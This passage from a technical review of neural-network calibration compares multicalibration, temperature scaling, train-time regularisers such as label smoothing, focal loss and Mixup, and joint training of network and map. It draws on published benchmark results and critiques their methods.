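for every group and every interval of predictions. Here h(X) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, while g(f(X)) is 1 if the prediction lies in the interval and 0 otherwise. In the hospital example, let Y be the event that the prediction is right. Hospital A supplies half of the images and has a gap of 10 points, so the left side is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. The same holds for B, and the network is multicalibrated only for α of at least 0.05.

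The original algorithm searches for a group and an interval that violate the condition, shifts the predictions there by their average gap, and repeats until no violation remains. It has to repeat because correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps with it. Shifting the predictions for a share s of all inputs by their average gap δ lowers the mean squared error by sδ². A violation means that s|δ| exceeds α, so each shift lowers the error by more than α². The error starts at no more than 1, so the algorithm makes at most 1/α² shifts, or 400 for α = 0.05. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the predictor becomes more complex as it improves.

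The argument assumes that the algorithm knows the true averages. On a finite sample, it can also fit noise. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular, image and language data, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset. The table gives the smooth ECE of the worst group for three networks:

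| Network and task | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original algorithm | Newer algorithm (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, medical visits | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.081 |

The differences for medical visits are within or close to the variation between runs. On tabular data, small neural networks generally gained little or nothing from multicalibration, with mortgage applications as the main exception. On images and text, the original algorithm improved the worst group in five of six cases. For a Vision Transformer on tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. But ordinary isotonic regression, which uses no group information, did even better on toxic comments.

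Multicalibration can also reduce accuracy. In the product review experiment, the original algorithm lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%. For a network on the mortgage data, the worst group's error was lowest when 40% of the training data was used for multicalibration. Accuracy was highest with 10%, about 2 points above its level at 40%. Another difficulty, according to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), is that the algorithms repeatedly round predictions to a finite set of values.

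*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) made the approach practical for large systems at Meta. Users list features such as age and country instead of defining groups. Boosted decision trees take these features and the current prediction as input and learn a correction to the log-odds. The procedure repeats with the corrected predictions until validation loss stops falling. In live tests, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models.

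All 27 models were boosted trees, so the result may not carry over to neural networks. Part of the gain also came from better ranking rather than better calibration. For one model, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones, rose from 0.53 to 0.66. An increasing map such as Platt scaling cannot change that ranking, so MCGrad also acted as a second classifier that extracted new information from the features.

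### When annotators disagree

Calibration sets often contain only the majority-vote label for each example. If seven of ten radiologists call an image malignant, its label is "malignant". A network can then assign nearly 100% confidence to that label on such images and look calibrated, although a randomly chosen radiologist would agree only 70% of the time.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 51 human annotations each. They fitted temperatures for a ResNet-50 on half of the images and computed the ECE on the other half, using labels drawn at random from each image's annotations.

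| Labels used for the fit | T | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 2.03 | 4.3% |
| All annotations | 3.18 | 1.5% |
| One random annotation per image | 3.17 | 1.5% |

Majority-vote labels make the temperature too low because they leave out the minority's answers. On images where 70% of annotators choose the network's predicted class, every majority vote matches the prediction, so minimizing log loss raises the confidence towards 100%. One random annotation per image works as well as all of them because random annotations include the minority's answers in the right proportion, so their log loss equals, on average, the log loss against the full distribution of annotations.

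More flexible maps did not help when they were fitted to votes. An input-dependent temperature gave an ECE of 4.4%, and Dirichlet calibration gave 4.5%. The effect of fitting to votes was larger for RoBERTa-Large, a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. A temperature fitted to votes left an ECE of 10.6%, compared with 2.8% for one fitted to single annotations.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found an effect in the same direction in nine combinations of model and dataset. Fitting to single labels instead of annotator distributions raised the Brier score by 0.002 to 0.134, with an average of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. But Dogah fitted one temperature with log loss and the other with the Brier score, on different data, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Tao and colleagues used the same loss and the same images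 for both fits.

A temperature of 2.03 suits a user who wants to predict the majority vote, but it is too low for one who wants to know how likely an individual annotator is to agree. The second user can refit the same map on raw annotations. If only the majority votes were kept, Tao and colleagues suggest mixing them with the uniform distribution, whose weight is one minus the average probability the network assigns to the voted class. This lowered the ECE to 1.6% on the photographs and 4.2% for RoBERTa-Large, though the improvement was much smaller in some of their other tests.

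### Why a temperature may not transfer

A temperature that is right for the calibration data can be wrong for new data in several ways.

**Harder inputs.** If a new scanner produces blurrier images and only 60% of the toy network's 95% predictions are right, the ideal temperature rises from 2.12 to ln 19/ln 1.5, or about 7.3. The old temperature still reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy from 35 points to 20, but the network remains badly overconfident.

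**Different class frequencies.** Suppose a disease affects half of the patients in the calibration set but only 10% of those at a new clinic, and that ill patients look the same in both groups, as do healthy patients. By Bayes' rule, every patient's log-odds of illness fall by ln 9, so a calibrated 80% becomes 31%. Platt scaling can subtract this constant, unlike temperature scaling. If the new frequency is known, one can compute the constant without new labelled images.

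A single calibration map can fail when the mix of groups changes. If hospital B starts to supply 80% of the X-rays, accuracy at 80% confidence falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%. The ECE could not measure the grouping loss in the original data, but the new mix turns part of that loss into calibration error. A map that also takes the hospital as an input would stay calibrated, as long as accuracy within each hospital did not change.

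In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested popular methods of estimating uncertainty on shifted data. According to Tao and colleagues' summary, calibration deteriorated significantly even for deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks.

A more flexible map does not by itself protect against a shift. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) examines networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Fitting a separate temperature for each node on the original data fails in the same direction as fitting a single temperature. According to the paper's analysis, separate temperatures help only if the shift affects some nodes more than others and the map has a signal of how strongly each node is affected. The structural features tested in the paper were not informative enough to provide that signal.

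### A test on eight real shifts

Many studies of calibration under shift use artificially corrupted images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, instead used eight tasks where the data change in realistic ways:

| Dataset | Images | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | Photographs | 17 | Subpopulations |
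| Entity30 | Photographs | 30 | Subpopulations |
| CameLyon | Tissue slides | 2 | Staining |
| CXR | Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, class frequencies, population |
| RETINA | Retinal images | 5 | Scanner, class frequencies, population |
| EMBED | Mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
| iCam | Wildlife photographs | 182 | Location, class frequencies |
| DomainNet | Photographs, then drawings and paintings | 345 | Image type, class frequencies |

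They trained 420 models, 240 from random weights across six architectures and 180 by fine-tuning foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. For each architecture and task, they used five training strategies: ordinary log loss, label smoothing (which softens the labels), entropy regularisation (which penalises confident outputs), both together, and focal loss (which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently). They then compared ten post-hoc methods by ECE and Brier score on both the original and the shifted data.

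### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

For a single network, the most effective change was to add a few images that had nothing to do with the task. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures for every task, including mammography. With temperature scaling, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take texture images equal to about 10% of the calibration set.
2. Label each with the uniform distribution, which gives every class a probability of 1/K.
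3. Fit one temperature to the combined set by minimising log loss.

A calculation with the toy network suggests why this works. Suppose we add ten texture images to the 100 calibration examples, and the network also classifies them with 95% confidence. With two classes, each texture image counts as half right, so the target confidence becomes (80 + 5)/110, or 77%, and the temperature rises from 2.12 to 2.41. This makes the network underconfident by 3 points on the original data, but if accuracy falls to 70% on new data, it is overconfident by 7 points instead of 10.

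In the experiments, methods that used texture images were the best calibrated under shift on all eight datasets, whatever the training loss. On five of them, however, better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on the original data. The ideal number of texture images varied, but 10% gave a good compromise for most methods and datasets. Since the images mainly lower confidence, they are unlikely to help when a shift makes a network underconfident.

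### Specialised methods, pretraining and ensembles

Methods designed for shifted data often added little. Energy-based scaling gives each input its own temperature, computed from the overall size of its logits. Its standard version also uses texture images, and when other methods received the same images, Roschewitz and colleagues found no significant differences between the methods. Plain temperature scaling was the most consistent. Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature according to an input's distance from its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. It helped on mammograms, but it made some methods worse on tissue slides and had little effect on many other datasets.

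The choice of training loss mattered mainly for uncorrected probabilities. Networks trained from scratch with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the lowest uncorrected ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets. On Living17 and Entity30, their uncorrected ECE was half that of networks trained with ordinary log loss. After post-hoc calibration, no alternative loss consistently beat log loss.

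Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, regardless of the post-hoc method used. Based on a comparison of model sizes, this advantage was attributed to pretraining rather than parameter count. These models still benefited from a calibration map, and temperature scaling with texture images gave the best average calibration over original and shifted data on six of the eight datasets.

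Ensembles of three networks were also better calibrated under shift than their individual members. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked better on shifted data, while applying it once to the average generally worked better on the original data. A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence when the members disagree. If three calibrated networks each give class 1 a probability of 80%, so does their average. If one gives it 20% instead, the average falls to 60%. Members probably disagree more often on unfamiliar inputs, so averaging lowers confidence where it should be lower. A temperature fitted to the average on the original data partly reverses this reduction.

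Texture images often worsened the calibration of ensembles, on both shifted and original data. This may be because averaging has already lowered the confidence. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend texture images for single networks and ordinary temperature scaling of each member for ensembles. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall. The study covered only image classification, and the best method varied between datasets.

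### Recalibrating on the new data

With labels from the new distribution, one can refit the map. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) notes that a significant shift may call for such a correction. If the toy network's accuracy is 60%, an estimate of it from 100 labelled images has a standard error of about 5 points. Even a map fitted to so few images would usually remove most of the 20-point error that the old temperature leaves.

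Refitting the map does not lower the refinement error, which this shift raises from 0.500 to 0.673. A model that always reports 50% would have a loss of 0.693. The recalibrated network would correctly report 60% confidence, but 60% accuracy is little better than chance. Lowering the loss further would require a map that uses additional information about the inputs, or a network that separates the classes better on the new images.

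## Is it better to change the training instead?

A calibration map cannot make a frozen network separate the classes better, so that improvement has to come from training. Train-time calibration changes the loss, the data or the training procedure so that the network produces better probabilities. These changes usually lower the network's ECE before any post-hoc correction, but in most comparisons the advantage shrinks or disappears once every network is temperature-scaled. Some changes also make right and wrong predictions harder to tell apart. The arguments for changing the training are strongest for data with overlapping classes. Several newer methods combine a training change with a calibration map.

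### How training changes act on the logits

Under ordinary log loss, a correctly classified training example always gains from a larger logit gap, so the gaps keep growing. Label smoothing removes this incentive by softening the label. If y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the new target is

$$\tilde y_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

The loss on one example is then lowest at a finite gap between the true class's logit and each of the others:

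$$\text{best gap} = \ln\!\left(1+\frac{K(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

With two classes and ε = 0.1, the best gap is ln 19, or 2.94, which corresponds to the toy network's 95% confidence. If a network is this confident on new data but right on only 80% of it, it is still overconfident by 15 points. Lowering its confidence to 80% would take ε = 0.4. The right ε therefore depends on the accuracy on new data, which nobody knows before training.

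A logit penalty adds α(|z₁| + … + |z_K|) to the log loss. Raising the true class's logit by a small amount δ lowers the log loss by about (1 − p)δ, where p is the confidence, and raises the penalty by αδ. Confidence therefore stops rising at 1 − α, which is again 95% for α = 0.05.

Focal loss multiplies the log loss by a weighting factor:

$$-(1-\pi_y)^{\gamma}\,\ln \pi_y,$$

where π_y is the probability of the true class. With two classes and γ = 3, the pull towards a larger gap is about 2,000 times weaker than under log loss at 95% confidence, but only 2.6 times weaker at 50%. Focal loss is not proper. If the true probability is 80%, the expected loss with γ = 3 is lowest at about 59%. This bias towards underconfidence can offset the overconfidence that comes from fitting a finite dataset, but nothing guarantees that the two cancel.

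Mixup changes the data. It blends two training inputs, x_i and x_j, in random proportions λ and 1 − λ, and blends their losses in the same proportions:

$$-\lambda \ln \pi_{y_i}(\tilde x) - (1-\lambda)\ln \pi_{y_j}(\tilde x), \qquad \tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j.$$

For a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, the loss is lowest at predicted probabilities of 70% and 30%, which correspond to a logit gap of only 0.85. The logits then have to change steadily between training points instead of staying extreme.

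Calibration penalties add a measure of miscalibration to the loss. In a simple form, the total for a batch is

$$\text{average log loss} + \kappa\,(\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy})^2.$$

Published versions use finer measures that gradient methods can optimise, such as bins with soft boundaries. But confidence near 100% incurs almost no penalty on training data that the network has memorised.

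### Regularised networks before and after temperature scaling

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such regularisation still helps when a calibration map follows. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from 20 online discussion groups. For label smoothing, the logit penalty and focal loss, they tried five strengths each and kept the one with the lowest ECE on the test data. They then fitted a temperature to each network on validation data. The table gives the ECE in percent before and after scaling, averaged over five runs:

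| Dataset | Log loss only | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.85 → 1.22 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 13.31 → 2.71 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Ordinary log loss is the worst choice on every dataset before temperature scaling, but the best on all three image datasets afterward. Its lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 is far smaller than the variation between runs, however, and the logit penalty does better on 20 Newsgroups after scaling. With histogram binning instead, ordinary log loss has the lowest average ECE on all four datasets.

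The regularisation strengths were chosen on test data, which favours the regularised networks and makes their results after scaling even less impressive. But the strengths were chosen for low ECE before scaling, and milder ones might have given a lower ECE afterwards. The main comparisons also use only ECE and accuracy, so they do not show whether the full probability vectors improved.

Scaling seems to have done so little for the regularised networks because their average confidence was already about right. Their fitted temperatures lay between 0.76 and 1.48, compared with 1.82 to 4.18 for networks trained with ordinary log loss. A single temperature cannot correct the error that remained. On CIFAR-10, the regularised networks were still overconfident on their least certain predictions.

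Wang and colleagues attribute this to lost information about which examples are hard. They assumed that networks learn hard images later, so for each training image they recorded the epoch from which the network classified it correctly for the rest of training. Under ordinary log loss, the largest logits covered a wide range, and their values tended to differ between images learned early and those learned late. Label smoothing and the logit penalty squeezed these logits into a narrow range where the two groups overlapped. The formula for the best gap predicts this, since label smoothing pulls every training example towards the same gap, however easy the example is.

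If compressing the logits does harm, stretching them might help, so Wang and colleagues tried an inverse focal loss, −(1 + π_y)^γ ln π_y, which gives more weight to confident examples. It generally made the uncorrected networks more overconfident, but after temperature scaling it gave a lower ECE than ordinary log loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Ordinary log loss still worked best on house numbers, and mild focal loss worked best on 20 Newsgroups, the smallest training set. Histogram binning showed no clear trend, so the experiment does not identify a better default loss.

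Other studies found similar results for label smoothing. Minderer and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with different amounts of smoothing and tested them on artificially corrupted images. The smoothed networks had the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but Minderer and colleagues recommended training without smoothing because of the results after scaling. Roschewitz and colleagues likewise found no loss that consistently beat log loss once they applied a calibration map.

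*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) also provides some theoretical support. It analyses a classifier whose weight penalty is chosen to minimise either the validation loss or the error rate. After temperature scaling, the two choices gave very similar calibration, with an error of around 0.1% at a confidence of 75%. Scaling also removed a peak in miscalibration that appeared when the model had just enough parameters to fit the training data. A Bayesian classifier was still slightly better calibrated than either.

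### When lower confidence hides mistakes

A hospital that sends low-confidence predictions to a physician needs wrong predictions to have lower confidence than right ones. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) measures this separation by the chance that a random right prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. In one example, label smoothing lowered the ECE from 4.8% to 3.9% but also lowered that chance from 90% to 78%. The paper reports a similar trade-off for many other calibration methods, including Mixup, and for most methods under natural distribution shift.

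The explanation is that these penalties lower confidence on all predictions, right or wrong. Singh and colleagues also derive a formula in which better separation lowers the ECE. But the derivation treats the network's accuracy as equal to the average accuracy of sorting right from wrong predictions over many thresholds. For a network with 80% accuracy and a separation of 90%, that average is only 63%, so the experiments are better evidence than the formula.

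Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most confidence calibration methods are useless or even harmful for detecting misclassified examples. Temperature scaling cannot undo this harm, because it barely changes the ranking of predictions by confidence.

Additional losses can also have no measurable effect at all. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, built a classifier that compares an image's features with a learned prototype for each class, and then removed its extra losses one at a time on CIFAR-10:

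| Loss removed | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0244 | 0.411 |
| Margin between the top two classes | 0.0225 | no significant change |
| Reconstruction of the prototypes | 0.0235 | 0.407 |
| Diversity of the prototypes | 0.0232 | 0.409 |
| Contrast between classes | 0.0238 | 0.407 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, whereas making the encoder shallower raised the log loss to 0.471. These results are only weak evidence against auxiliary losses in general, because three runs per variant are enough to detect only large effects, and the removed losses were meant mainly to improve the features rather than the calibration.

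The main result of *VOLTA*, an ECE of 0.010 against 0.027 for ordinary temperature scaling, is also hard to interpret. Only the proposed model used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and its ECE was more than twice the reported 0.010 in the experiment that removed parts of the model. A variant without the adaptive temperature had a lower ECE than the full model, at 0.0072.

### What each approach costs

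| | Calibration map | Training change |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Usually seconds, on stored outputs | A full training run for each setting |
| Labelled data | A calibration set | Validation data to choose the strength |
| Access needed | The network's outputs | The weights and the training data |
| Predicted classes | Unchanged with an accuracy-preserving map | Can change |
| Class separation | Cannot improve | Can improve or get worse |
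| When the data change | Refit the map | Train again |

Tuning can take most of the effort of changing the training. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the best label smoothing strength ranged from ε = 0.01 on house numbers to 0.09 on CIFAR-100, and small deviations from it could raise the ECE considerably. The best strength also fell as they enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set, so a team that collects more data may have to tune again. Temperature scaling needs no such search because fitting the temperature finds its best value.

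Regularisation can also reduce accuracy. Focal loss lowered it from 64.6% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 72.9% to 59.2% on 20 Newsgroups. Stronger logit penalties, with α of 0.05 or more, made training fail on both datasets. The regularisation strengths in these experiments were chosen for calibration alone, and in other experiments accuracy fell less or even rose. *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration* (Tao, Dong and Xu, 2025) reports that a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 reached 75.5% accuracy with log loss and 77.3% with focal loss. Training a 110-layer ResNet with the Brier score lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 74.9%.

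A calibration map also has drawbacks. It needs labelled examples that could otherwise be used for training, and someone has to fit, test and maintain an additional component. Changing the training also requires some held-out labelled examples, to choose how strong the change should be.

### When classes overlap

Some problems may be too hard for temperature scaling, however well the temperature is fitted. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, consider inputs that could belong to either of two classes. In their simplest example, the inputs are points on a line and the K classes come in pairs. Each class is spread evenly over an interval of length 1, and the two intervals in a pair overlap over a length of 1 − α. A point in the overlap is equally likely to belong to either class, but a training example there has only one label.

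The theorem concerns networks that fit every training example confidently. The labelled class's logit must exceed every other logit by more than ln K, and the other logits must differ from one another by at most a constant. The labelled class's logit must also change little around many of the training points.

1. Take a training point labelled A in the stretch that A shares with B. The correct probabilities nearby are 50% for A and 50% for B.
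2. The network's logit for A exceeds its logit for B by more than ln K. At a temperature below 1, the gap widens, so B's probability stays below 1/K.
3. A temperature above 1 narrows the gap, but it also raises the probabilities of the other wrong classes. Their logits are close to B's, so B still gets a probability of order 1/K.
4. Half of the inputs nearby belong to B, and each of them has a log loss of order ln K at any temperature.

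If q(X) holds the true class probabilities for input X, and f_T(X) the network's output at the best temperature, then the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(X)\,\|\,f_T(X)\bigr)\bigr] \;\ge\; c\,\Bigl(1-\alpha-\frac1K\Bigr)\ln K$$

for some constant c > 0. The uniform distribution also has an error of order ln K. With many classes and substantial overlap, the scaled network is therefore no better than a uniform guess, up to a constant factor. This holds even if one chooses the temperature with full knowledge of the true probabilities.

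The theorem extends to inputs with many dimensions. It shows that such networks exist for almost every large training set, but not that training will find one. Real networks separate their logits widely enough to meet the theorem's condition, which is a gap of ln 10, or about 2.3. For a ResNeXt-50 on CIFAR-10, the largest logit averaged 14.6 on the training images and the second largest averaged 0.4.

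Mixup avoids the problem because it also trains the network between the training points. Many pairs of examples can blend into the same point in the shared stretch, and some of these pairs contain examples of A and some of B. The loss there is lowest when the network predicts a weighted average of the pairs' labels, which gives both classes a substantial probability. Chidambaram and Ge proved that the error then stays below a constant that does not depend on the number of classes or the overlap.

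That bound limits the error but does not bring it to zero. The proof also requires blends of d + 1 nearby points for inputs with d dimensions, which is impractical for images, and it assumes that non-overlapping classes lie far apart.

### How much of this error is miscalibration?

The theorem compares each output with the true probabilities for that input. For log loss, the difference between them is the sum of calibration error and grouping loss, so it also counts information the network has lost.

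Suppose there are 100 classes with α = 0.5, and the network predicts A on all of A's unshared stretch and on half of the shared inputs. For each of these predictions, it gives A a logit of 15 and every other class a logit of 0. Half of the predictions fall in the unshared stretch, where all are correct, and half fall in the shared stretch, where half are correct. Overall, 75% of these inputs belong to A and 25% to B. The best temperature, about 2.6, gives A a probability of exactly 75%, and top-class calibration is perfect.

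The theorem's measure is nevertheless 1.365. Of this, 0.216 is grouping loss, because the network gives the same output in the shared and unshared stretches. The remaining 1.149 is calibration error, which arises because temperature scaling divides the other 25% equally among 99 classes, so B gets 0.25% instead of 25%.

Matrix scaling could correct this second part, because it can raise B's logit whenever A's is high. The theorem therefore proves a limit of temperature scaling, but a more flexible map could correct most of the error in this example. The theorem also has little relevance to users who need only the confidence in the predicted class, or to problems with two classes.

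### The label-noise experiments

To create overlaps in real data, Chidambaram and Ge paired each class with another and changed a share of its training labels to those of its partner. They trained ResNeXt-50 networks with ordinary log loss followed by temperature scaling, and compared them with Mixup networks that had no calibration map. The table gives the test log loss for each, with the value for temperature scaling first:

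| Dataset | No noise | 25% noise | 50% noise | Uniform prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.01 / 0.82 | 3.21 / 1.31 | 5.95 / 1.77 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.50 / 2.46 | 6.38 / 2.98 | 8.02 / 3.54 | 4.61 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.69 / 0.34 | 1.68 / 0.85 | 4.18 / 1.50 | 2.30 |

Mixup gives a lower loss in every comparison, and its loss rises more slowly as the noise increases. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its networks also made fewer mistakes, which explains part of the gap. On house numbers, they had a much lower loss despite making more mistakes, so the advantage there must come from better probabilities.

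However, the temperature-scaled results are implausibly poor. The last column is ln K, the loss of a uniform prediction. A high enough temperature brings any network close to this value, yet six of the nine scaled networks did worse, including the one trained on CIFAR-100 without added noise, so the fitted temperatures were probably far from optimal. Chidambaram and Ge followed the 2017 implementation, whose original optimiser sometimes failed to converge.

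At 50% noise on CIFAR-10, a well-fitted temperature would lower the loss to about 2.30 or less, cutting Mixup's lead from 4.18 to at most about 0.53. Since the loss could be even lower, these figures do not show whether Mixup would beat a properly scaled network at this or any other noise level.

The same problem affects an experiment on artificial data with two normally distributed classes in 300 dimensions. When the classes were closest together, the loss was 4.30 with temperature scaling, 0.82 with Mixup and 0.74 with blends of five points. A constant prediction of 50% would have given a loss of 0.69.

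Dual focal loss, which takes account of the runner-up class as well as the true one, also provides evidence for changing the training. Tao and colleagues reported that a ResNet-50 trained with it on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 1.1% without any calibration map. The same architecture trained with log loss had an ECE of 17.5% before temperature scaling and 5.7% after it. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 0.5% with dual focal loss, while with log loss it was 4.3% before temperature scaling and 1.4% after it. A training change can therefore beat temperature scaling on ECE, but without log loss or Brier scores it is unclear whether the probabilities were better overall.

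### Choosing the epoch by the loss after scaling

Training and post-hoc calibration can also share the work. Calibration error and refinement error usually reach their lowest values at different epochs, so stopping at the lowest validation loss is a compromise between the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network develops as follows:

| Epoch | Calibration error | Refinement error | Validation loss |
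|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

Ordinary early stopping chooses epoch 20. If temperature scaling then removes all the calibration error, the final loss is 0.52. Epoch 40 looks worst before scaling but has a loss of 0.47 after it.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* therefore proposes fitting a temperature on the validation data after every epoch and keeping the network with the lowest loss after scaling. The extra fits take little compute because they reuse the network's validation outputs. Ranjan and colleagues noted in 2024 that choosing the epoch by the loss after post-hoc corrections brings large gains, which the newer paper explains in terms of refinement error. In its experiments, the method gave lower test losses across several architectures and types of data.

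The loss after scaling can also be used to choose the strength of regularisation. *Rethinking Early Stopping* proves that, in regularised logistic regression, calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different strengths. Under this criterion, label smoothing or weight decay would be used to separate the classes, and the calibration map would correct the confidence. Wang and colleagues instead chose strengths by the ECE before scaling.

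The method may select the wrong epoch when a single temperature cannot remove all the calibration error, because the loss after temperature scaling then overestimates refinement error. The best epoch may also come later than with ordinary early stopping, which makes training longer.

### Clipping the features

Feature clipping leaves the weights alone but corrects the network at an earlier point than most maps do. Tao and colleagues noticed that confident mistakes tended to come with unusually large values among the features that feed the last layer. They limit every feature x to a range from −c to c,

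$$\tilde x = \max(\min(x, c), -c),$$

and choose c by minimising log loss on validation data. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, clipping raised the average entropy of confident wrong predictions from 0.08 to 0.57 and that of confident right ones from 0.003 to 0.15. It thus lowers confidence more where the network is wrong, which a single temperature cannot do for predictions with the same logits.

| Network and dataset | No correction | Temperature scaling | Clipping | Both |
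|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.5% | 5.7% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.7% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 6.7% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 5.2% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

These ECE figures favour clipping on most convolutional networks, but it helped little on the Vision Transformer, which made far fewer extremely confident predictions. Clipping had no effect on networks trained with label smoothing on CIFAR-10. It can change the predicted class, although accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 changed by at most 0.21 points. It also needs access to the network's internal features, and the evaluation again relies on ECE.

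### Retraining only the last layers

In 2024, Jordahn and Olmos proposed a compromise between changing the training and correcting confidence afterwards. Their two-stage method trains the whole network, then freezes the earlier layers and trains the last ones again. A probabilistic version replaces the final hidden features with a distribution and averages the predictions over random draws from it. Both versions use the training set, so they need no separate calibration set, but they can change the predicted classes.

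*Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) compared the probabilistic version with other methods on a 101-layer ResNet. On CIFAR-10, its log loss was 0.34, compared with 0.38 for temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, its log loss was 1.81, compared with 1.78, and accuracy dropped from 65% to 53%. The method compared better with temperature scaling on shifted data. With ten draws per prediction, its log loss was 0.91 versus 1.19 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 2.66 versus 3.32 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, though its accuracy on the latter was still 7 points lower.

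### Training the network and the map together

In October 2026, Kalampalikis and colleagues went further and trained the calibration map together with the network. Post-hoc calibration fits a map to whichever network training happened to produce, although many other networks would have fitted the training data equally well. Joint training lets the map influence which one emerges. Each step computes the log loss L on one batch of training data and updates both sets of parameters:

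$$\theta_{\text{map}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{map}} - \lambda_{\text{map}}\nabla L, \qquad \theta_{\text{net}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{net}} - \lambda_{\text{net}}\nabla L, \qquad \lambda_{\text{map}} < \lambda_{\text{net}}.$$

The only difference from ordinary training is that the map learns more slowly than the rest of the network. The map can be a temperature, a matrix or the network's own last layer. Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend the last layer as the default, and using it adds no parameters. On CIFAR-100, the last layer learned at a hundredth of the speed of the rest of the network.

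The slower rate comes from the theory of games in which a leader anticipates a follower's response. Here the map is the leader and the network is the follower. The simplified updates do not guarantee the best solution of that game. Part of the effect may arise simply because a last layer whose weights hardly change cannot enlarge the logits by increasing those weights.

| Method | SVHN: accuracy, log loss | CIFAR-10: accuracy, log loss | CIFAR-100: accuracy, log loss |
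|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 95.8%, 0.32 | 90.5%, 0.64 | 65.0%, 2.98 |
| Label smoothing | 96.0%, 0.23 | 90.1%, 0.43 | 65.8%, 1.58 |
| Temperature scaling | 95.8%, 0.19 | 90.5%, 0.38 | 65.0%, 1.78 |
| Joint training, last layer | 95.8%, 0.16 | 89.9%, 0.38 | 70.5%, 1.08 |

The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, where accuracy also rose by more than 5 points, so much of the gain probably reflects better class separation. On CIFAR-10, joint training only tied with temperature scaling, and post-hoc matrix scaling beat both with a log loss of 0.28. On CIFAR-100, post-hoc matrix scaling did not converge.

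The comparison does not isolate the effect of the two speeds. The jointly trained networks started with a learning rate ten times as high as the baseline's and cut it tenfold every ten epochs. That schedule alone can change both accuracy and overconfidence. Joint training still used held-out labels, because Kalampalikis and colleagues chose the learning rates and the best epoch on validation data. It removes the separate fitting stage, but a team that follows the same procedure needs a validation set anyway and could fit a temperature on it with almost no extra computation.

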